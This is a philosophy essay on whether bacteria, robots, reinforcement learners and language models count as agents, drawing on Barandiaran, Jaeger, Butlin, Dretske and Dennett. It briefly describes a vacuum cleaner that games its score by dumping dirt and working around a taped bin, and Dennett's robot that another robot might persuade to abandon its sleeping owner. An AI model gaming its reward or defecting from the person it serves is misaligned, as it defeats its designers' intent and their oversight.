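A bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient uses sugar to make its enzymes and membrane, so it continually produces itself. It would break down without food, so sugar is good for it and certain other chemicals are bad for it, regardless of what anyone thinks. It is also the source of its own movement, because it controls how often it tumbles, and the sugar it reaches helps keep its flagella turning.

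Barandiaran and colleagues point out that the bacterium does all this without being able to detect that it is moving through space. Its Umwelt is even sparser than the tick's.

Their definition applies to a system in a particular interaction, so the same creature can be acting in some interactions and not in others. The kitten is acting when it crawls towards its mother, but not when she warms it.

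### The verdict on language models

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, applied these conditions to ChatGPT and concluded that it is not an autonomous agent. It lacks individuality because people build it and keep it running. It isn't even clear whether the individual would be the text passing through the network, the network itself, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever program it is running.

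Barandiaran and Almendros also think a language model lacks normativity, since nothing threatens it if it answers badly. Engineers chose the measure of error that its training reduced. They add that a language model never realises it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it to look. This is no longer a safe generalisation, and they mention that developers now often build self-evaluation into models that reason before answering. Such a model can catch its own error halfway through a calculation. They could still say that it is checking its work against a standard it got from training and loses nothing if it skips the check.

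Barandiaran and Almendros are less firm about interactional asymmetry. A bare language model does nothing until a prompt arrives, and then it produces text one piece at a time by a fixed procedure, like something rolling downhill. But each piece becomes part of its next input, and a language agent's notes and tools let its current actions affect much later ones. Barandiaran and Almendros concede that these extensions increase the asymmetry, and that the model can then partly escape its reactive nature "by rewriting the landscape" it rolls through.

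They compare a language model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to carry out a plan. The comparison may help their opponents more, because the hero is clearly an agent and his notes let him pursue his goal from one day to the next. But he was also a living person with needs before he wrote any notes, and they think a language model has nothing comparable.

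Barandiaran and Almendros call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks" rather than dismissing language models as mere parrots. In their view, its output has the structure of purposeful activity because it learned from text that people wrote for a purpose, but ChatGPT has no purpose of its own in writing.

### Organisms and algorithms

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) reaches a similar conclusion about algorithms in general. He says their goals always come from outside them, and he contrasts algorithms with organisms in three ways.

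The most basic difference between organisms and programs is self-production. An organism must work constantly to stay in existence, but a user can store a program, erase it and reload it without affecting how it performs. Certain tardigrades, tiny animals that live in moss, come close to this, since they can dry out, stop nearly all their chemistry for years and revive when wet. Jaeger could answer that a dried tardigrade isn't acting, and that once it revives it must feed and repair itself again.

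Jaeger also contrasts how organisms and computers are embodied. Engineers keep a computer's software separate from its hardware so that one machine can run many programs. In a cell, the two produce each other, since DNA encodes the enzymes that copy and read it. Proteins must also fold into the right shape, which depends on conditions throughout the cell that the DNA doesn't specify. Jaeger doesn't think that putting an algorithm in a robot would remove this difference, because the software still wouldn't have made the robot's sensors and motors.

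Jaeger's last contrast, taken from the statistician Leonard Savage, is between large and small worlds. In a small world, such as chess, every problem has a definite starting point, target and set of possible steps. In a large world, information is scarce and often misleading, so an organism first has to work out what matters. Jaeger holds that algorithms always operate in small worlds, because people fix the format of every input and nothing is inherently relevant to an algorithm.

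This argument is convincing for a chess program but less so for a language agent that searches the web for the cause of a software fault. The agent's input always arrives in a fixed format, but the pages it finds may be incomplete or false, and nobody has listed the possible causes in advance. A bacterium's receptors also limit what it can detect. Jaeger answers that the bacterium makes its own receptors and that evolution has fitted them to its needs. This difference is real, but it is mostly the difference in self-production already discussed.

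Formosa and colleagues put more weight on the niche. They describe agency as making decisions that suit the system's own needs and challenges within its "ecological niche". They think a system without a body engaged with such a niche cannot interact in real time, direct itself or learn as it goes. A robotic vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room seems to do at least some of these things, so their case depends mainly on the requirement that an agent have needs of its own. The cleaner's job is to remove dust, but it doesn't need dust the way a bacterium needs sugar.

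### The argument in steps

These writers emphasise different things, but their views fit together into a single argument:

1. An agent acts in pursuit of goals that are its own.
2. A system has goals of its own only if things can go well or badly for the system itself.
3. Things can go well or badly for a system itself only if it must act in order to continue existing.
4. A system must act in order to continue existing only if it has a niche, which contains what it needs and which it has to deal with to get it.
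5. No current AI system has a niche of this kind.
6. Therefore, no current AI system is an agent.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Many people will question premise 2, since a chess program seems to have the goal of winning even if winning does it no good. Whether a goal chosen by a designer can be the system's own is a large, separate question.

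Premise 3 is doubtful even for animals. In many species of octopus, the mother stops eating while she guards her eggs and dies at about the time they hatch. She is surely doing something, and she can do it well or badly, but she isn't keeping herself alive. Jaeger says that organisms sometimes sacrifice themselves for offspring or relatives, and that evolution can explain most such cases. Evolution can explain why the octopus has this goal, but the goal still isn't to stay alive.

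Barandiaran and colleagues can accommodate cases like this more easily because they allow norms that are only indirectly connected with survival. They think norms can also come from self-sustaining psychological or cultural forms of life. This makes premise 3 more plausible, but the premise then no longer requires an agent to be struggling to stay alive.

### What counts as a niche?

Premises 4 and 5 depend on what a niche is. On the *history* reading, a system has a niche if it belongs to a kind that evolved in some habitat. On the *survival* reading, its surroundings are such that it will cease to exist unless it acts well in them now. On the *affordance* reading, its surroundings only have to offer it possibilities for action. These come apart in unusual cases:

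| System | Evolved in a habitat? | Must act well to survive? | Has affordances? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger born in a zoo | Yes, but not in a zoo | Hardly | Yes |
| Tapeworm in a rat's gut | Yes | Yes | Yes, but few |
| Conscious patient on life support | Yes | No | Yes, but few |
| Robot that must recharge | No | In part | Yes |
| Language agent | No | No | Yes, if it has goals |

A niche can be inside another animal, as the rat tapeworm's is. The rat finds and digests the food, and the worm absorbs it through its skin. But the worm must keep its place in the gut, and it even moves along the intestine as the rat feeds.

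The tiger is harder to explain on the survival reading. Keepers bring its meat, so it has to do little more than eat to survive. When it plays with a ball or hides from visitors, it is acting, but its life doesn't depend on how well it does these things. Its body is still working to keep itself alive, but it does that even when the tiger is asleep.

Barandiaran and Almendros observe that when a nurse cares for a hospital patient, the care serves the patient's needs but isn't the patient's action. This seems right about the patient's breathing if a ventilator does it for her. But suppose she can still move her eyes, and uses them to pick out letters on a screen and write to her daughter. Writing to her daughter is plainly her own action, even though she would go on living without it.

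Barandiaran and Almendros can explain this because they think people maintain an identity as well as a body. A person also consists of connected habits, interests and plans, which she maintains by acting on them, and the letter may be part of how this patient remains a mother. This is plausible, but it means the survival reading is wrong if survival means staying alive.

The history reading gets the tiger, the tapeworm and the patient right, and it excludes every machine. But if a laboratory assembled a mouse molecule by molecule, the mouse would sniff around for cheese like any other, and it would be odd to say that it wasn't looking for any. Someone who accepts Millikan's theory of proper functions might hesitate to agree, because this mouse's brain states have no evolutionary history.

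The biological view of agency doesn't require an agent to have an evolutionary history. Barandiaran and colleagues think even very simple protocells could be agents, and they note that researchers can now make them. Fulda likewise separates the question of whether an organism has purposes from the question of what its parts were naturally selected to do.

In the late 1940s William Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, built small wheeled robots called "tortoises" that returned to a lighted hutch to recharge when their batteries ran low. The hutch was a source of power for a tortoise but not for a cat. The tortoise's need to recharge was a little like hunger. A mouse that starves cannot be restarted, but when a tortoise failed to reach the hutch and stopped, anyone could charge its battery and set it going again, so stopping was not much like death.

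A language agent doesn't have even this much at stake, but it seems to have affordances. A command line lets it delete files, and an online form lets it send an application. Barandiaran and Almendros say that tools define the "bodies" and environments of these systems, though they put "bodies" in quotation marks. On Walsh's account, something is an affordance only if it helps or hinders a system in pursuing its goals, so we have to know whether the language agent has goals before we can say whether it has affordances. The affordance reading therefore can't exclude the language agent without a separate argument that it has no goals.

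### Machines with something to lose

The philosopher Margaret Boden asked in 1999 whether metabolism is necessary for life, and distinguished three senses of "metabolism". In the weakest sense, a system metabolises if it depends on energy, which is true of any running program. In a stronger sense, it must have its own supply of energy and budget it, as a robot with a battery might. In the strongest sense, it must also use that energy to build and maintain its own body, as cells do. Boden argued that if life requires metabolism in the strongest sense, neither creatures simulated in a computer nor robots without biochemistry are alive.

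A critic of the niche argument can accept this and still ask why *acting* should require metabolism in the strongest sense. It isn't obvious that a robot must have built its own body for steering towards a charger to count as an action.

Barandiaran and colleagues would answer that they never required metabolism, because they hold that being alive is enough for agency but isn't necessary. They require a network of processes that depend on each other and would each run down without the others, and activity that helps keep the network going. Habits are one possible example. Someone who takes the same path to work every day strengthens the habit by walking, and the strong habit keeps her on the path. They suggest that a robot could have habits that sustain themselves in this way, and in 2009 they described this as an almost unexplored line of research.

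Researchers had already built machines that regulate their own condition. In the 1940s the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, which changed its own settings at random whenever one of its readings left a set range, and stopped when the readings settled. In 2000 Ezequiel Di Paolo applied a related idea to simulated light-seeking robots, whose artificial neurons changed their connections if their activity rose too high or fell too low. When he swapped the left and right sensors, the robots turned away from the light at first, but given enough time many learned to approach it again, which the thermostat with the rewired heater could never do.

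In 2019, Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed building robots from soft materials that can tear, with sensors throughout to detect damage, so that each robot would have a body to look after.

On the biological view, these machines still lack norms of their own. Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent's norms to come from within, but a designer chose the range the simulated neurons should stay in, and the robot didn't fall apart if they left it. A soft robot can suffer real damage, but it cannot rebuild itself from materials it finds. Jaeger thinks an artificial agent would have to generate its own hardware to suit its own goals, which would require far more adaptable materials and a new kind of computer. If anyone ever makes an artificial general intelligence, he expects it to come from a biology laboratory.

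This is a fair answer about existing machines, but accepting it means granting that a manufactured thing could be an agent. Whether a *program* could be one is less clear. Jaeger accepts that programs can simulate self-production, as some have since the work of the mathematician John von Neumann. But he relies on a disputed mathematical argument that no algorithm can fully capture an organism. The more familiar worry is that simulating something doesn't produce it, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. But a computer that works out a chess move has really worked it out, and we can't assume that acting is more like the storm than like the chess move.

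There is also a simpler way to give a machine something to lose. Suppose someone gave a language agent a bank account and let it run only while it could pay for its own computing. Whether it kept running would depend on how well it did its work. But it would be strange if this made it an agent, because an identical system with free computing could do the same work in the same way. Defenders of the biological view can agree, and say that having to pay an outside bill is no substitute for an organisation in which every part depends on the others. The example therefore counts less against Barandiaran and colleagues than against the simple version of premise 3, on which any system that must act to continue existing has something at stake.

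### Life or agency?

One could suspect that these conditions define life rather than agency. Barandiaran and colleagues say that a living thing is an agent, at least if it has to regulate its interactions with its surroundings. On this account, a dandelion is an agent and AlphaZero isn't, no matter how many moves ahead it plans.

They can fairly reply that the person with the tremor, the kitten and the dandelion are all alive, so a definition of life would not rule out the tremor as an action or identify the kitten's mother as the one doing the warming. Their conditions do both, and those conditions came from ordinary ideas about doing something, not from biology. They also don't think life is necessary for agency, so the two cannot be the same.

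But the tremor and the kitten show only that the conditions are good at separating what a living agent does from what merely happens to it. The individuality condition is mostly what excludes machines, and the main argument for it is the regress of observers. This argument shows only that some agent must be able to mark itself off without help, not that every agent must. The first reader can't have learned from someone who could already read, but most of us did, and we can still read. In the same way, a machine could owe its boundaries to people and still act within them.

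We can often settle where a machine ends by asking what we want to know about it, as we did when deciding whether to count a thermostat's designers as part of the system. This gives us a reason to doubt an argument Barandiaran and colleagues could make, that if a machine has no boundary of its own, there is no fact about what it is, and so no fact about what it does.

Fulda offers another way to use biology to explain agency without making it part of the definition. Honey, water and milk are made of different molecules, but all are viscous, because viscosity is a matter of how a fluid flows. The molecules explain why each fluid flows as it does. Similarly, he proposes that agency is a matter of how a system responds to its affordances, and that the self-maintenance Moreno and Mossio describe explains how organisms are able to respond in that way. He allows that agency may exist in different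 forms in single cells, larger organisms and swarms.

Fulda says that guided missiles and thermostats also pursue goals, but that they are not agents because their goals come from their designers. Since self-maintenance is no longer part of the definition, he can't exclude machines for lacking it, so his case against them depends on where their goals came from.

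## Can a goal set by a designer be the system's own?

Jaeger makes the same objection to algorithms that Fulda makes to guided missiles. He allows that algorithms can have purposes and even choose between tasks without help. But he thinks their objectives always come from a person in the end, so that if an algorithm acts at all, it acts on behalf of somebody else.

Acting on someone else's behalf doesn't usually stop anyone from being an agent. A lawyer acts for her client, but she has her own reasons for doing so, such as the fee or a sense of justice. A chess program has no earlier goal that could give it a reason to pursue winning. If its programmers had put a minus sign in front of the score by mistake, it would have searched just as thoroughly for losing moves. So it can look as though only the programmers want anything, and the program is just their means of getting it.

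### Dretske on learning

The philosopher Fred Dretske thought that behaviour is an action only if thought governs it, and that this requires learning. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, breaks his account into three conditions. The system must have an internal state that correlates with some feature of its surroundings. It must learn to behave in a certain way when in that state. And it must learn this partly because the state correlates with that feature.

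Suppose a bird pecks at various things and finds that red pellets taste good. Its visual system goes into a particular state whenever a red pellet is in view. The taste strengthens the link between that state and pecking, and it can do so only because the state is a reliable sign of pellets. Dretske would say that from then on, the state is the bird's belief that a red pellet is in front of it, and that this belief explains why it pecks.

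Dretske wanted the content of the belief to make a difference to behavior. When a singer's high note shatters a glass, the meaning of the word she is singing has nothing to do with the shattering. In the bird, by contrast, the state came to control the pecking because of what it indicates.

A thermostat also has a state that occurs when the room is cold and turns on the heating, but an engineer made that connection. The scarlet gilia, a wildflower, changes the colour of its flowers at the height of summer. Something inside it must track the season, but the plant didn't learn to do this. On Dretske's account, neither the thermostat nor the plant acts.

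This gives us a possible answer to Jaeger, since a machine could learn something its makers never put there. Dretske was not consistent about machines. In 1993 he wrote that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because genuine intelligence has to be learned and anything artificial is not. Butlin finds this surprising, because Dretske had discussed learning in artificial neural networks a few years earlier. In a letter to Dennett, Dretske also accepted that an artefact could come to have meanings of its own through experience, though it could not have them when it was built. The letter seems closer to his theory, because someone can make a machine without making everything it later learns.

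In 1991 Dennett asked why learning should count when evolution and design don't. His *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988) had already given a good example. A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest, which leaves it with all the food. It never learned to do this, but its ancestors did better when they did it. Like the bird's pecking, the behaviour exists because of its results, but the trial and error took place over many generations. Dretske was willing to say that there are no innate beliefs, which suggests that the chick isn't acting. But the chick gets the egg onto its back, heaves it up the side of the nest and tries again if the egg rolls back, which looks like a clear case of doing something.

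Jerry Fodor raised another problem. Dretske held that a state can be wrong about the world only once learning has settled what it indicates, so he needed a point at which learning ends. Fodor questioned whether there is such a point.

Learning and design are also harder to separate than they seem. *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), a reply to Dretske, distinguishes how a system acquires a state from how that state comes to represent something. Engineers could build in a state that represents nothing at first but is bound to represent something once the machine is running. Although the engineers supplied the state, its meaning would come from its later history.

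Still, one reason to treat design differently is that an engineer who connects a thermostat to a heater already knows what to do about cold rooms, and the thermostat only applies that knowledge. The bird, by contrast, learned about the pellets by eating them. Neither the cuckoos nor anyone else worked out what to do about the eggs. So I doubt that an agent must have learned its behaviour, but learning is the clearest case in which we can't credit the behaviour to someone else.

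### Labelling pictures and playing games

Butlin thinks that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. His example is AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that sorted photographs into a thousand categories. During training, the network gave each category a probability for a given photograph, and the training procedure then adjusted its connections to make the correct label more likely next time. Patterns of activity that correlated with pandas came to produce the answer "panda" because of that correlation. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, but it doesn't seem to pursue any goal.

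Butlin says that the image classifier AlexNet has a function but not a goal. The heart also has a function, but we don't consider it an agent. AlexNet's label for one photograph doesn't affect which photograph comes next, so AlexNet cannot learn to do something now for the sake of a later result.

DQN, a DeepMind system from 2015 that learned to play Atari video games, can learn to choose moves that lead to points later. It receives the picture on the screen and the score, but no information about which move was correct. Moving a paddle to the left now may make the ball bounce back instead of going past, and a move that earns nothing may be the only way to reach a position where DQN can score heavily.

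Under Butlin's amendment, an agent must behave as it does because of a learning process that takes account of how its outputs affect the inputs it receives next, and that works to increase some kind of reward over an extended period of activity. Systems trained by reinforcement learning meet this condition, but image classifiers don't.

### Learning to wait

DQN uses a method called Q-learning. The system keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of how much reward it will get in total if it takes action a in state s and then carries on as well as it can. After each action it works out how far off the estimate was:

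error = R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

This quantity is the temporal-difference error. R is the reward the system has received, s′ is the state it has reached, and a′ is the action it estimates to be best there. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The system then moves its old estimate towards the new one by adding a fraction of the error, set by the learning rate.

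Suppose that in state 1 a system can either take a reward of 1, which ends the episode, or wait. Waiting gives no reward but leads to state 2, where the system can collect a reward of 10 before the episode ends. The discount factor γ is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.5, and every estimate starts at 0. Each pass consists of two episodes. In one, the system takes the reward of 1, and in the other, it waits and then collects the 10.

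On the first pass, the error for grabbing is 1, so its estimate rises to 0.5. The error for waiting is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, because the system's estimate of state 2's value is still 0. Then the system collects the 10, and its estimate for collecting rises to 5. At this point, its estimate for grabbing is still higher than its estimate for waiting.

On the second pass, the error for waiting is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its estimate rises to 2.25. The estimate for grabbing rises only to 0.75.

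| | Grab (state 1) | Wait (state 1) | Collect (state 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After pass 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 5 |
| After pass 2 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| After pass 3 | 0.875 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| In the long run | 1 | 9 | 10 |

Waiting never earned a reward by itself, and nobody labelled it as the right answer, so its estimated value rose only because of what it led to. But the system had to keep trying both actions. If it had always picked the one with the higher estimate after the first pass, it would have kept grabbing forever, which is why engineers usually make such systems try something else from time to time.

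The example also separates what the designer supplied from what the system learned. The designer chose the learning rule, what counts as a reward, and, by setting γ, how much later rewards count. With a γ of 0.05, waiting would never be worth more than 0.5, and the system would learn to grab. But the designer didn't need to know that waiting leads to the 10. The system came to aim at state 2 because of what happened when it got there.

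### How much does history matter?

Suppose we now recorded the trained system's choices and used them as labels to train a second network, just as AlexNet learned from labelled photographs. The second network would also wait in state 1, but Butlin says it would not be an agent. The 10 explains why "wait" was in its training data, but the network did not learn from the 10 itself.

He also says that a reinforcement learner is still an agent after engineers stop its training, because its behaviour still comes from the right kind of process. Kenton and colleagues generally deny that frozen policies are agents, since neither the frozen learner nor the copycat would change its behaviour if that behaviour stopped working.

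If agency depends on history, a creature with no history can't be an agent. Philosophers have imagined a "swampman", a perfect replica of an adult human that forms by chance in a swamp. Butlin accepts that the swampman would not be an agent at first. But if an alligator chased him, he would run, and it would be hard to believe he wasn't trying to get away.

Butlin looks at a system's history because what happens in the moment doesn't seem to distinguish AlexNet from DQN. Neither does much reasoning before it produces an output, and they differ in why they produce it. This is a good reason to treat a system's history as evidence of what its behaviour is for, but I don't think it shows that a system needs such a history to have a goal.

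His view has some other odd results. Take a system that has to learn which of several slot machines pays best. Butlin says it is generally not an agent, because pulling one lever doesn't change the choices it will face next. A gambler doing the same thing would be acting, though she could also get up and leave. Planning isn't enough either, if a programmer supplies the model of the world and the system learns nothing. On this view, Deep Blue would not be an agent, even though it looked ahead, but AlphaZero would be one because it learned from its own games.

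Butlin applied the test to language models in 2022. A model that learns only to predict the next word in existing texts is in the same position as AlexNet, because its guesses never change the text it is reading. He concluded that such a model is not an agent, but noted that engineers sometimes trained these models further by reinforcement learning.

### Reasons for waiting

A system that learns by Q-learning ends up with a number for waiting but no record of why waiting is good. Other reinforcement learners also build a model of their surroundings. R-Max, for example, keeps one table of where each action leads and another of how much reward to expect in each state. To choose an action, it calculates which sequence of actions over the next several steps will yield the most reward.

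The two systems respond differently if state 2 stops giving a reward after both have finished learning. The Q-learning system still has a value of 9 for waiting. With the same settings as before, it will wait six more times without reward before that value falls below 1 and it starts to grab. The system with a model can switch as soon as its table records that state 2 gives no reward.

Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that systems which search ahead with a model like this can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons. This fits Davidson's idea that a belief and a desire together give an agent her reason. The system waits because waiting leads to state 2 and state 2 gives a reward of 10. It stores both facts, and changing either record could change its choice.

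*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) goes further and defines an agent by its ability to model the outcomes its actions would have. By this definition, the Q-learning system seems not to be an agent, and it is hard to see how a bacterium could be one. It seems better to follow Butlin, who treats acting for reasons as one of several forms of agency and counts the simpler learners as agents too.

But someone else still decided that the reward of 10 was worth getting, even if the system can use a model to work out how to get it.

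### The coin machine and the sleeper's robot

Dennett used two thought experiments to argue that our own goals also come from elsewhere. He was mainly interested in what gives mental states their meaning, but his argument applies to goals as well.

An American drinks machine has a device that accepts quarters. When someone puts one in, the device goes into a state, Q, which means roughly "this is a quarter". If a worthless metal disc of the right size and weight puts it into Q, the device has made a mistake. Now suppose a Panamanian drinks company chooses the machine for use in Panama because it accepts quarter-balboa coins minted from 1966 to 1984. These were struck from the same metal stock as American quarters, and standard machines can't tell them apart. Although nothing inside the machine has changed, Q now means "this is a quarter-balboa", and the device makes a mistake when an American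 quarter puts it into Q.

Few people object to saying that a drinks machine has no meanings of its own, and that what its state Q means therefore depends on what people use the machine for. When Dennett raised a similar example, Fodor said it was irrelevant for that reason.

Dennett then imagines that you want to see the twenty-fifth century. You can sleep in a capsule until 2401, but something has to protect the capsule and keep it supplied with power. A fixed building couldn't move out of the way if somebody decided to put a road through it. So you build a giant robot to carry you, find energy and keep out of danger.

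Since you will be asleep, the robot will have to make its own plans. Other sleepers may have built robots too, and yours may have to compete or ally with them. It might spend a century on a project you would never have thought of. Another robot might persuade it to give up your safety for some other cause.

If an artefact's goals all belong to its maker, then this robot never plans or decides anything, however it behaves. But the biologist Richard Dawkins described humans in much the same way, as survival machines that evolution built for the benefit of our genes. We eat, hide and fall in love because doing so helped our ancestors' genes to spread. By the same reasoning, then, our goals would really belong to our genes.

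Dennett thinks that our goals are both real and derived, and that the robot's could be too. Our goals have also moved away from spreading our genes. People who use contraception, for example, know that they are trying to avoid pregnancy. The robot's goals may similarly move away from what the sleeper wants.

### Genes and breeders

One could reply that genes are not designers and don't want anything, so our goals didn't belong to anyone before us. The robot's goal was first the sleeper's, since she really did want to wake up in 2401.

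Dennett agrees that genes are stupid and that evolution has no foresight. In a later paper, *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"*, he discusses a critic of Darwin who complained in 1868 that it was absurd to think something could make a perfect machine without knowing how to make it. Dennett thinks this is just what Darwin discovered. But he also holds that we can fully understand natural selection only by treating it as if it had reasons. Von Bülow (2014) argues in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances* that we don't need to do this, because talk of nature's beliefs adds nothing to the explanation, and that we can credit natural selection with "design" only in the minimal sense that it fulfils its "function".

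Von Bülow seems right about this, so the robot's origins do differ from ours. But I don't think that difference can determine whose goal it is, because some animals have designers too. Shepherds spent generations deliberately breeding from the dogs that were best at gathering sheep, so a border collie has her urge to herd largely because it suited them. Yet when she gets out at night and rounds up the neighbour's ducks, she is the one herding them, not the shepherds.

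A defender of Jaeger's view could answer that the breeders started with an animal that already had goals. Jaeger says that the first goal of any organism is to go on existing, and that nobody told it to. He thinks this goal comes from the way organisms produce themselves, and that it allows them to act on their own behalf or refuse to act. The collie was already looking after herself, and the breeders only redirected some of what she did. The sleeper's robot would look after itself too, but only to protect the sleeper, so it would have no reason to carry on if she died in 2200.

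This is a better reply, and it shows that the collie has a goal the robot lacks. But it doesn't show that the robot lacks the goal of protecting the sleeper, since an octopus that starves beside her eggs still has the goal of protecting them.

The phrase "on behalf of" also obscures the difference between supplying a goal and having it. Russell and Norvig's vacuum cleaner keeps dumping its dirt back out because its score depends on how much it picks up. The designers supplied this objective, but nobody wants the machine to do this, and they would stop it if they saw it. So the designers don't have the goal of picking up as much dirt as possible, whether or not the machine does.

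Jaeger could say that nobody has the goal, and that the machine is only carrying out a badly written instruction. That would be right for a machine with a fixed routine. But if the cleaner learned for itself to tip out the bin, and found another way to get at the dirt when someone taped the bin shut, we could no longer explain what it did by an instruction, because the designers never gave it one that mentioned tipping out the bin.

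### Having, choosing and revising a goal

When we say that a goal is someone's own, we may mean that she has it, chose it, or could give it up if she reconsidered. A goal can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. A newborn baby that turns its head to find the breast has a goal, but it didn't choose the goal and can't reconsider it. Someone who grew up on a farm may never have chosen to become a farmer, but she can ask herself whether she likes it and sell the farm if she doesn't. A smoker may have chosen to start smoking but be unable to stop wanting cigarettes.

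Being an agent can't require choosing all of one's goals. To choose a goal for a reason, we must already care about something, and if we chose that too, we must have cared about something before it. Eventually we reach a goal that we had without choosing it. The lawyer who took the case for the fee, for example, never chose to prefer comfort to hunger. She has many more goals than the chess program, but she didn't choose the ones she started with either, which weakens the contrast between them.

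Being able to revise one's goals is a more realistic demand. Formosa and colleagues make it part of what they call autonomous agency, which requires much more than basic agency. Autonomous agents have values that are authentically their own, which they can reflect on and change. In the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's version of this idea, we can have desires about our desires, as when a smoker wants a cigarette but wishes she didn't. Some critics think even this isn't enough, since a person may reflect on her values and approve of them only because an oppressive upbringing taught her to.

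Formosa and colleagues compare current AI systems to people who grew up like this. Training, data and feedback impose "values" on a system from outside, often along with human prejudices, and the system can't step back and criticise them.

The comparison is good, but it counts against one of their reasons for denying that AI systems have even basic agency, which is that designers fix the systems' objectives in advance. Suppose a girl's family raises her to believe that she exists to serve a husband. As an adult she cooks his dinner every evening and can't imagine wanting anything else. We might say that she isn't autonomous and that her family did her a great wrong, but cooking the dinner is still something she does. Her upbringing can explain why she has this goal only if she does have it.

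They also borrow an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, of a man stuck in a pit who can choose only whether to drink a drop of water now or later. They would not call him autonomous, because his choices are so limited, but he is still doing something when he drinks the water.

The comparison also fails because the woman could have had a different life, and there may still be things she would enjoy if anyone let her find out. The Q-learning system had no wishes before its designer gave it a reward, so the reward didn't displace any. It would be odd to call the system oppressed, but for the same reason it is odd to call its goal alien, since a goal can be alien to someone only if it conflicts with her other goals or values.

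A system with only one reward would also have difficulty revising its goals, even if its engineers let it. It can give up the aim of reaching state 2 when state 2 stops producing reward, because it can judge that aim by the reward, but it has nothing to judge the reward itself by. People usually revise one goal because of another, as when the farmer sells her farm to live near her grandchildren. An engineer could change the system's reward, but then the engineer, not the system, would have revised the goal. The sleeper's robot is more like us if another robot can really persuade it to change sides, because it must then have already cared about something the other robot could appeal to.

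The ability to question one's own goals may matter a great deal for blame. We often blame a person less if she could never have questioned the values she acted on. But minimal agency can't require this ability, unless we accept that bacteria, cuckoo chicks and newborn babies never do anything. An agent only needs to have a goal. It has one if it acts as it does because of what its actions lead to, and can find another way without help when its usual one fails.

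By this standard, there is only a weak case for calling a guided missile an agent. It can correct its course when the target turns, but if that stopped working, it would have no other way to reach the target. The case would be just as weak if nobody had designed the missile.

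## Does it matter that others built the environment?

In the late 1960s, engineers in California built Shakey, a wheeled robot that could plan a route through several rooms and push blocks. They also gave the rooms plain walls and large, simple blocks that the robot's camera could pick out. *Agents without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) describes how the roboticist Rodney Brooks became dissatisfied with robots that needed such carefully engineered surroundings and set out to build ones that could cope with change.

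A similar complaint could be made about current AI systems. AlphaZero plays on a board where nothing happens except legal moves, and a language agent works through a harness, a command line and websites that people made. If an agent must be able to find another way to its goal without help, we may wonder whether a language agent ever does anything on its own.

The usual reply is that people also use their intelligence in surroundings that others built. A surgeon uses scalpels and anaesthetics that others invented, and she learned anatomy in a language that others developed, but she still performs the operation.

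### What the reply can prove

The complaint counts against agency only if we add a general principle, that nothing which depends on surroundings others built is an agent. The reply is an argument against that principle:

1. Human beings depend on surroundings that others built.
2. Human beings are agents.
3. Therefore, something can depend on surroundings that others built and still be an agent.

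This argument is valid, and it needs only one clear case. People sometimes make the bolder claim that *all* intelligence works in surroundings that others built, which is harder to defend. A young octopus grows up without parents, and nobody teaches it to hunt or finds it a den. It does breathe oxygen that plants and algae produced, but if that makes its surroundings "built", the word no longer describes anything special about AI.

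The argument removes one reason for denying that a language agent acts, but it doesn't show that the agent does act. It applies equally well to a dishwasher, which depends on plumbing that others installed.

An opponent can also fall back on a narrower principle. Perhaps people need built surroundings only to do things *well*, while an AI system needs them to do anything at all. So it matters how much people depend on built surroundings.

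### Ants, earthworms and explorers

In *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of *The Sciences of the Artificial*, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon described an ant walking home across a beach. The ant climbs a steep slope at an angle, goes round a pebble and stops to meet another ant. Drawn on paper, its path looks complicated. But the ant has only a rough sense of where home is and deals with each obstacle as it comes, so Simon suggested that most of the path's complexity comes from the beach.

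He then proposed that the same is true of people, with two qualifications. He limited the claim to thinking, leaving out "glands and viscera", and he counted the information in a person's memory as part of her environment. The second qualification is a large concession, because it makes nearly everything a doctor has learned part of her environment. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, suspect that this view makes the mind smaller than most people would accept.

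Some real ants also determine more of their own path than Simon's ant does. Desert ants wander about looking for food and then run almost straight back to the nest. When researchers glued stilts to their legs before the return trip, the ants walked too far, which suggests that they track distance by their steps. Even in Simon's example, the beach explains the ant's detours but not why it keeps turning back towards home.

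Nobody built the beach, however. For surroundings that others made, we can look at what biologists call niche construction. In 1983 the geneticist Richard Lewontin wrote the traditional picture of evolution as a pair of equations, with O for the organism and E for its environment:

dO/dt = f(O, E)

dE/dt = g(E)

Here the organism changes to suit its environment, while the environment changes independently of the organism. Lewontin thought the second equation should be dE/dt = g(O, E), because organisms change their environments too. In *Niche Construction* (2003), John Odling-Smee, Kevin Laland and Marcus Feldman argued that these changes can alter evolution, because later generations inherit the changed environment along with the genes.

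One of their examples is the earthworm, whose kidneys are suited to life in fresh water. It survives on land because worms tunnel through the soil, coat it with mucus and drag leaves into it, which makes the soil's water easier to absorb. A young worm hatches into soil that other worms have already worked, and we still say that it burrows. The builders don't have to belong to the same species either, since a hermit crab lives in a shell that a snail made.

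Human surroundings include a great deal of knowledge. In *The cultural niche* (2011), Boyd, Richerson and Henrich describe how the Central Inuit survived winters in the Canadian Arctic, where temperatures averaged −25 to −35 °C. The warmest clothes came from caribou killed in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness. Women made boots waterproof by sewing them with bone needles that left holes narrower than the thread. There was no wood to burn, so people burned seal fat in lamps carved from soapstone. Boyd and his co-authors doubt that anyone could work all this out alone.

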